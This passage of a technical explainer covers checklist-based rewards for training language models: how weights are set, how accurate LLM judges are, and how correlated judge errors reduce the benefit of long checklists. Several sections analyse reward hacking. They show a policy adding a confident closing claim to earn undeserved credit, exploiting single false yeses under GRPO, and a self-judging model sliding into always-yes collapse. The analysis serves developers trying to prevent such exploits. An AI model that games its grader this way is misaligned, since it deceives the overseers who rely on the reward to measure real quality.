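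The flipped version gives higher scores, and even the off-topic reply earns 0.29. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, under both conventions, and the flipped scores are uniformly higher. The two are still equivalent for GRPO. If N is the total weight of the faults, the flipped score is (W·S + N) / (W + N), which rescales and shifts every score for a prompt in the same way. The advantages in the example are −0.16, +1.30 and −1.14 under both. The choice matters when a developer raises negative scores to zero or adds the checklist score to another reward.

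A more important choice is where the questions' weights come from. Gunjal and colleagues have a model label each question as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and they set the weights for these labels by hand (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively). RLCF uses the importance weights that its question writer supplies. It then takes two responses to each prompt, keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and trains on them with DPO.

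Mu and colleagues fit the weights to data, because their checklist doesn't supply the whole reward. They add it to a reward model that people's judgements of helpfulness have already shaped:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is a probability derived from the judge's answers. For each prompt, a model writes four replies of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. The weights should put these in the right order, and the fitting procedure minimises the average over all pairs of

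max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

Suppose the reward model gives 3 to a set of bomb-making instructions and 1 to a polite refusal. The loss starts at 3 and reaches zero only when the judge's answers favour the refusal by at least 3, putting its total score at least 1 ahead. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them. Hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer.

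A weighted sum lets strong answers on some questions make up for a failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that clinical standards don't work this way, and tests grouping related questions into units that count only if the response passes every question in the unit. Dash and colleagues include a milder correction in their reward. A response that passes every question gets 1, and any other response gets only a fraction of its share of yes answers. Ban and colleagues use some questions purely as vetoes. If the judge finds a known trick for raising their preference model's score, the image loses any positive reward from that model, but an image without the trick earns nothing extra.

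In one variant of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge reads the response with its checklist and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so no formula is needed to combine the answers. This avoids hand-tuned weights, but the developer can no longer see how much each question contributed.

### Do these rewards improve the trained model?

Mu and colleagues compared three models: one trained only on helpfulness data, one that also had human safety labels, and one that used rule-based rewards instead of those labels. Team members judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model has to do well on both to score high.

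| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model with human labels was the safest of the three, but it lost on F1 because it refused about 15% of the safe requests. An earlier version refused all of them because the human data had too few examples that ranked a needless refusal low, and the researchers had to fix the data before the comparison. So the result may reflect that dataset as much as human feedback in general.

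The lead over the helpfulness-only model is small, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Rule-based rewards made a clearer difference on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of replies safe with rule-based rewards, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 98.8% for the model with human labels.

The RLCF paper compares its checklists with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also compares them with an overall score from 0 to 100 that the same judge gave without a checklist, again averaged over 25 attempts.

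| Test | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The strongest evidence for checklists comes from comparing the second and last columns. The judge's scores made the policy slightly worse on InFoBench when there was no checklist, but improved it by six points when there was one. RLCF also uses the checking programs, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference. Even without those programs, though, the checklist did better than the overall score on FollowBench (73.8% against 70.3%).

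The title's claim that checklists are better than ordinary reward models is too broad. Checklists do better on tests of following detailed instructions, though they beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench. Skywork is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval, two tests of general chat. On RewardBench, which measures how often a scoring method picks the better of two responses, checklists reached 71.4% on the safety questions, against 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The designers of RLCF say it is no substitute for safety training.

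The checklist-based rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* also beat direct ratings from a judge. The published gains are for the best of several variants, so a developer who picked one in advance might see smaller gains. In the same paper, Gunjal and colleagues found that checklists especially helped smaller judges and narrowed the gap between small and large ones.

Dash and colleagues found something similar. After 500 steps with the 20-billion-parameter judge, training on a checklist gave an IFEval score of 84.20, against 80.80 with a single yes/no verdict on the whole response. With the 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict scored slightly higher, 85.58 against 85.00. Checklists may therefore improve instruction following less as judges get better. Training on exact program checks gave a score of 88.92.

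### Can a developer adjust a constitution's weights?

Gaebler and colleagues wanted a reward whose parts a developer could change one at a time. Of their 329 items, they used the 89 whose scores varied most between responses in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. To set the starting weights, they gave a model the full constitution, had it rank several responses to each prompt, and fitted the weights that best predicted those rankings from the item scores. They later trained the same model that did the ranking and scoring.

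A judge can't answer some questions from a single response. For example, praise for a poem might be flattery or deserved. The judge therefore gets a new response to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the verdict on the poem changes.

For Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models tested, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The model's own rankings had favoured responses that leaned towards the user's opinion. This preference would have been hard to spot in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and replace it with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same happened with written arguments, which were not in the training data.

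Adjusting other weights also steered the models. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less moved the models' answers to the right, even on topics not covered in training. Raising the helpfulness weights made the models more helpful with harmful requests as well, so the developer still has to decide how much harm to accept.

The checklist can also protect against bias in the rankings because it leaves out some of the information they contain. In one experiment, the researchers altered the preference data to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models. The checklist reward mostly didn't, because its item on discrimination records whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not in which direction.

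These results come from fine-tuning the model to imitate the highest-reward response in a fixed pool that the researchers wrote for each prompt. This is a gentle form of training because the model never searched for new responses that exploit the judge. Gaebler and colleagues say their experiments don't show what would happen under reinforcement learning.

### Can the policy judge itself?

Using one model as both policy and judge saves the cost of running a second model, and may be the only option when no stronger judge is available. QA-LIGN does this with a frozen copy of the starting model, so training can't change the judge. Dash and colleagues instead used the same parameters to write the responses and answer the questions about them, so every update changed both the policy and the judge.

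The policy can then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming more willing to answer yes, and the basic objective does not favour the first. In a test by Dash and colleagues, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps, a failure they call *always-yes collapse*.

The method adds three safeguards. The judge answers each question several times, which reduces noise. The model also trains as a judge, both on examples with known answers and on its own recent responses where the repeated answers mostly agree. Finally, if a response failed at least one question, a penalty lowers the rate of yes answers wherever the judge gave a mix of yes and no.

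With all three safeguards and eight answers per question, the policy scored 77.02 on IFEval after 100 steps, about three points above its starting score. Leaving out the policy's own recent responses and using three answers per question gave 75.56, and a stronger penalty lowered that to 74.77. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of about a point could be noise. The safeguards prevented the collapse over this short run, but the same starting model had reached 82.41 by step 200 when trained with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge and no such safeguards.

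## How often does the judge answer correctly?

In several recent tests, a good judge agreed with a human annotator about 90% of the time, roughly as often as two annotators agree with each other. Weak judges do far worse, and some are close to guessing. Even a judge that is right 90% of the time can provide a poor reward, depending on which answers it gets wrong.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for 200 of them. The judge answers yes to 95% of those 200, or 190. It also answers yes to 10% of the other 800, which adds 80 false positives. It has answered 910 questions correctly, so its *agreement* with the truth is 91%, but 80 of its 270 yes answers, or about 30%, are wrong.

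When responses are better, a smaller share of the same judge's credits are wrong. If the responses satisfy 800 of the 1,000 questions, 20 of its 780 credits are wrong, or 2.6%. Wrong credits therefore make up the largest share where the policy is weakest, for example early in training or on hard questions.

A judge can also reach high agreement by always giving the more common answer. If the correct answer is yes for 20% of questions, a judge that always answers no reaches 80% agreement. Researchers use three other measures to correct for this.

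- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on satisfied questions and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, here (95 + 90) / 2 = 92.5%. Guessing scores 50%.
- *Cohen's kappa* is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is what the judge would reach by giving the same number of yes answers at random. In the example it is 0.27 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.638, which gives a kappa of 0.75. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0.
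- *Macro-F1* averages two F1 scores, one for yes answers and one for no answers. Each combines how many of the judge's answers of that kind are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

| | Judge, 20% satisfied | Same judge, 80% satisfied | Always no, 20% satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91% | 94% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0 |
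| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Share of credits that are wrong | 30% | 2.6% | gives no credits |

Balanced accuracy is the measure most directly linked to the reward. If the judge's errors are random, the average reward is higher for satisfied questions than for unsatisfied ones by 1 − p − q, where p and q are the judge's error rates on the two kinds of question. This gap equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A balanced accuracy of 92.5% gives a gap of 0.85, while 50% gives a gap of zero and so no signal to learn from.

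A judge with a low overall error rate can still be strongly biased in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu assembled the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so almost every error raised a score. Five of the 130 questions accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

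### Long reports and coding sessions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of judges with 2,458 items, each pairing one question with one piece of AI output. For 1,615 items, the output is a research report, and these reports average 7,100 tokens. For the other 843, it is the full record of a coding agent's work, including tool calls and failed attempts, and these records average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

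The table shows balanced accuracy for eight of the 18 models tested, averaged over four categories of question.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
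| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best models match people on reports and come within about a point of them on coding sessions. If anything, the comparison favours the people, because the final labels were based on human annotators' answers. However, Peng and colleagues had removed questions that were subjective, impossible to verify or made up of several independent conditions. QA-LIGN's checklist contains questions of the last kind, so a judge would probably do worse on it than on a filtered set.

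Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.6 on the reports, which is close to guessing and, by the formula above, would leave a reward gap of only 0.03. This is a reason for caution about small judges, including QA-LIGN's, which came from the same Llama family. QA-LIGN's judge may have scored differently, though, because it was an uncensored variant and read much shorter texts. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since Qwen3.5-9B is about as small and scored 88.1. A developer limited to a small judge may gain a lot by choosing a newer one.

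An overall score can also hide types of question on which the judge does worse. GPT-OSS-20B scored 80.0 on whether a coding agent had achieved the requested outcome, but 59.2 on questions about the agent's use of tools. Questions about tool use often require the judge to check many steps spread through the record.

Peng and colleagues read through the best models' wrong answers and found two main types of mistake. Judges gave credit for partial evidence, or they added requirements that the question did not contain. For example, if the question is "Does the reply name the tree and give its height?", a judge might credit a reply that only names the tree, or reject "116 metres" because the height isn't also in feet.

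Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made errors on different items. The average overlap between their sets of errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. Judges with similar scores can therefore reward quite different things.

### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the items. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but the same instruction lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, by 9.2 points. The sample had only about 170 coding items, so some of these changes could be noise. Developers would do better to test a prompt on the judge they plan to use than to rely on this pattern.

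Putting several questions into one call saves money because the judge reads the text only once. This made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding sessions every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five questions, often by ten points or more. Batching seems to do little harm when responses are short. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge answers a whole checklist in one call, and asking each medical question separately changed its agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

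Another option is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and it was larger on coding sessions. Voting removes errors that the judge makes only occasionally, but not ones it makes every time.

Voting over repeated answers improves accuracy little for some judges. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-OSS-20B's answers to questions about step-by-step mathematics solutions. Its repeated answers to the same question agreed 98.3% of the time, but it matched human annotators on only 89.3% of questions, so most of those disagreements would remain no matter how many votes were taken.

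### How much does a stronger judge help?

Mu and colleagues measured how accurately models of four sizes classified their true-or-false statements about replies. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Judge | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

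The smallest model did worse than a coin toss, which can happen when a judge gives the rarer answer too often. All four figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers measured them on the same hand-labelled replies they used to tune the prompts. The results also date from 2024, and small models have improved since.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares more recent models as training judges. The judged responses came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. These responses had no human labels, so the paper treats the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the correct answer. A *reference judge* is a stronger model or panel, like this one, that checks the training judge but never supplies the reward. FP stands for false positives and FN for false negatives.

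| Candidate | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | FP, medical | FP, science | FN, medical | FN, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
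| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls the FP and FN figures rates, but they are shares of all questions, since a judge's three figures for each field add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of all medical questions, so its false positive rate, the share of *unsatisfied* questions that it credited, must be higher. It would be 74% if half the questions were unsatisfied.

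The reference judge makes mistakes too. The researchers tested its three members separately against about 3,200 expert labels in each field, and their macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the three models used to check it. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

GPT-4o-mini trailed GPT-OSS-120B by 4 to 6 points on the expert labels, compared with 9 to 16 points in the table. The tests used different responses and measures, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the answers counted as GPT-4o-mini's errors in the table may be on questions where the larger models agree with each other but not with experts. The difference between the judges does matter in training, where GPT-4o-mini gave the policy far more to exploit.

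### Do judges agree with people as often as people do?

The newest judges come close in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals. Its judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each answer every question three times. Two human reviewers independently answered 852 of the same questions.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
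|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the other | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| A single judge's answer with a reviewer, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of all nine answers with reviewer 1 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of all nine answers with reviewer 2 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Majority of all nine answers, where the reviewers agree | 95.8% | 0.89 |

A judge's rate of agreement with a reviewer can differ from its accuracy, because the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on about 90% of yes/no questions. If the judge's errors are also independent of theirs, a judge that agrees with either reviewer 90% of the time is right about 94% of the time. The last row reduces this problem by leaving out the questions on which the reviewers disagreed.

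Xie and colleagues found similar agreement on their mathematics solutions, with a kappa of 0.76 between GPT-OSS-20B and the human annotators. Their sample came from steps 20 to 200 of a training run that used this judge, whereas most other figures in this section describe responses that no policy had optimised for the judge. However, the annotators were two of the researchers. The team also didn't report results by training step, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell as training went on.

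Medical conversations have proved harder to judge. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a panel of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on yes/no questions from HealthBench. The panel's majority answer had a macro-F1 of 0.68 against the majority of physicians. With HealthBench's official grading prompt, the score fell to 0.62. The models ran at low reasoning settings, and physicians often disagree with one another on these questions, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, using a recent model does not guarantee high agreement with experts.

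### Too generous or too strict?

Studies differ on whether judges err more often by being too generous or too strict. Every candidate in the table of training judges made more false positives than false negatives, in both medicine and science. A common cause was a question that covered several requirements and a response that met only some of them. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, almost all the errors were also too generous.

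Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found that LLM judges were stricter than human experts. They trained a model to write research plans, and three machine-learning experts assessed the plans for each of 100 research goals. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking then judged the same plans. When most experts said that a plan failed a checklist item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. When most experts said that it met the item, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Averaging the two rates for each judge gives a balanced accuracy of about 60% to 70%.

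But the judges and the experts applied different standards. The judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific, well justified and cost-efficient, and fail the item if that part violated any of them. The experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. A plan that met a requirement in a needlessly expensive way could therefore pass with the experts and fail with the judges. Much of the judges' apparent strictness may come from their instructions rather than the models.

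Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient when they graded items directly. Their training judge was a version of Qwen3-30B, which did worst among the candidate judges. Telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its answers closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4.

Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient also depends on the material. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but it accepted near-matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction on a new task, and has to measure false positives and false negatives separately on the kind of response the policy will write.

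A stricter judge is not necessarily better. On the trained model's plans, GPT-5 Thinking agreed with 29.3% of the experts' passes and 95.0% of their failures, for a reward gap of only 0.24. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too generous in Zhu's test, but its gap was 0.90. A generous judge carries a different risk, because a policy can learn which unsatisfied questions the judge marks as satisfied.

### Can judges check one another?

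Several judges can agree on a wrong answer, which matters if developers rely on agreement to avoid paying for expensive human labels. In an example from Han and Kim, a HealthBench question passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a made-up test case, the user had already supplied everything needed, and the response was just a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, from different companies, both passed it. Claude's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its final answer was still "true". Wording questions positively would avoid this particular problem.

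Judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *SLR-Eval*, two of the nine judge answers to a question matched 94.1% of the time on average, while a judge and a human reviewer matched 89.9% of the time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a reference judge with three members. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of questions but scored only about 80 against experts. The three together did no better when a question counted as failed only if all of them said so, scoring 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

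Statistics borrowed from exam testing can also mislead. KR-20, for example, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people taking it, and can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

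Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree more also makes them more accurate. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of a checklist on which their five judges disagreed most to make them clearer, without showing it any human labels. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

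Rewriting the same number of other parts, chosen at random, left agreement among the judges almost unchanged. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher than after rewriting the disputed parts, though that difference could be chance. On HealthBench's yes/no questions, the rewrites had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with the experts. This evidence is weaker because the rewrites changed only five of the 34 question types, and those five covered 15% of the test items.

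The likely reason is that a clearer question can still have the wrong meaning. Suppose some judges count "roughly 1,200 years old" as an admission of uncertainty about a tree's age and others don't. Rewriting the question to specify that "roughly" is enough would make the judges agree, even if the developer wanted the reply to say that nobody has dated the tree. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous questions, then settling their meaning with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to annotators.

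## Do many questions cancel out the judge's errors?

A long checklist gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, but each mistake affects the score less. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many questions. Adding questions doesn't remove mistakes caused by something in the response, such as a confident tone, because these can push many answers in the same direction.

### Which errors change what the policy learns?

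Let z be 1 if a response satisfies a question and 0 if it doesn't. The judge credits satisfied questions at a rate t, the *true positive rate*, and unsatisfied ones at a rate f, the *false positive rate*. Its average answer is then

expected answer = f + (t − f)z

For a whole checklist of equally weighted questions, z becomes the share that the response satisfies. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2 for every response, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7z. It ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1, but better responses still have a higher expected reward as long as t exceeds f.

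Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the policy writes four replies. On a ten-question checklist, reply A satisfies nine questions, B seven, C five and D three. The table shows their expected rewards and GRPO advantages in two cases. In the first, the judge's error rates are the same for all four replies. In the second, D ends with "This covers everything you need to know" and the judge tends to accept that claim, which raises f to 0.7 for D.

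| Reply | True share | Reward, equal error rates | Advantage | Reward, D adds the sentence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.83 | +1.34 | 0.83 | +1.18 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.69 | +0.45 | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.55 | −1.52 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.41 | −1.34 | 0.76 | +0.51 |

With equal error rates, the advantages match a perfect judge's exactly, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the shrinking of the gaps between them. These are averages, though, and a single scoring is noisy. If the errors are independent, B outscores A 9% of the time and ties with it another 16%. Using many questions reduces this noise. On a checklist of 167 questions with the same true shares, B would outscore A less than once in 10,000 times.

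More questions don't cancel out the errors caused by D's closing sentence. D's expected reward is 0.76 with either ten questions or 167, and the longer checklist only makes D beat B more reliably. A trick that raises the false positive rate from f to f′ adds (1 − z)(f′ − f) to the reward, so the worst replies gain the most from it. D gains 0.35, while A would gain only 0.05.

Real judges also make harmless errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares twelve judges' scores with human scores on 977 Portuguese exam essays, graded from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge that is equally strict with every response does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. But the strictness must stay constant within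 a group. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points on average, so if each version scored part of a group, the policy would learn from which version scored each response.

### Are QA-LIGN's 167 checks independent?

Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn keywords or styles that the judge scores highly. They argue that their checklist greatly reduces this risk, because a policy would have to exploit 167 independent checks at once.

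But all 167 checks are prompts to the same model. If that model treats a confident tone as evidence, it may do so whether the question is about accuracy, sources or clarity.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effect of such shared errors on an average. If n answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, the average is about as noisy as one based on

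effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. However large n becomes, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. If they had voted independently with the same individual error rates, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

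Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and judges can make errors together on hard items. But differences in difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. Two other datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

These figures describe several judges answering the same question, whereas QA-LIGN has one judge answering many questions about the same response. Calculating ρ for QA-LIGN requires correct answers to its questions, which Dineen and colleagues don't provide. The values of ρ below are therefore assumptions, chosen to illustrate how quickly the effective number falls.

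| Assumed ρ | 40 questions | 167 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 167 |
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 62.8 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.391 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the judge's errors on different questions have a correlation of even 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, averaging 167 questions reduces error only as much as averaging 18 questions with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 40 questions to 167 adds the equivalent of little more than one independent question and quadruples the number of judge calls.

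There is also evidence that judges share errors on checklist questions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets and gave the same questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of those answers may be defensible, because human raters had also disagreed on most of the questions. Still, models built in quite different ways made the same errors, so the cause probably lies partly in the response, which a policy controls, or in the wording of the question.

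### Does a policy have to fool every question?

Even if all 167 questions were independent, a policy could gain from an undeserved yes on just one. Suppose the five replies in a GRPO group have the same unweighted average score across the questions, and one reply then gains an undeserved yes. Its reward rises by only 1/167, or about 0.006, but its advantage becomes +2 and that of each other reply becomes −0.5. Fifty undeserved yeses would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and the undeserved yeses are the only source of variation here.

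Replies usually differ in other ways too, so one extra yes changes the advantages only slightly. But it changes them in the same direction every time the trick appears, while random errors vary in direction and tend to cancel over many updates.

Gates and minimums reduce the reward a policy can gain from some tricks. In QA-LIGN, a failed gate sets its dimension's score to −1, and otherwise the score is the lowest grade. A policy therefore gains nothing from fooling the judge on one question while another in the same dimension holds the score down. The next table simplifies this to four yes/no questions and compares averaging the answers with giving credit only if all four pass. Again t is 0.9, and a trick raises f from 0.2 to 0.7.

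| Questions satisfied | Average, no trick | Average, trick | All must pass, no trick | All must pass, trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

When a reply must pass all four questions, the trick gains 0.24 instead of 0.50 for a reply that satisfies none of them, but it becomes about three times as valuable for a reply that satisfies three. The strict rule also denies credit to a third of the replies that deserve it. The figures in the last column are still calculated as if the judge's four answers were independent. If one mistaken impression determines all four, a reply that satisfies none of the questions could pass up to 70% of the time.

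A gate also makes a lot of reward depend on one answer, because a single wrong "yes" can move a dimension's score from −1 to 1. While QA-LIGN's harmlessness cap applies, a wrong "yes" raises the reward only if it is on a harmlessness question. The policy therefore only needs wrong answers on the few questions that hold back a dimension close to passing, not on all 167.

### Does one impression spread to every answer?

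A rater's overall impression can influence separate judgements, such as when a teacher who likes an essay's style also gives its argument a higher mark. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. A judge with this bias would make correlated errors across the questions in a checklist.

Sunkavalli measured the correlation among the five sub-scores that each Portuguese essay received, after using a statistical model to account for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. The remaining correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

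Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether the judges show more halo than people do, because the results depend so much on the essays and the statistical model. The planned comparison, which used human raters of English essays, suggested more halo in the judges. But when Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, they showed less. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59.

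Asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduced the halo in five of six cheaper judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If these figures were correlations between a judge's errors on different questions, 167 questions would be worth 6.1 independent ones instead of 3.2. This is only a rough guide because the remaining correlation can also reflect real qualities of an essay that the model missed. QA-LIGN counts one call per question, so it should already have most of this benefit.

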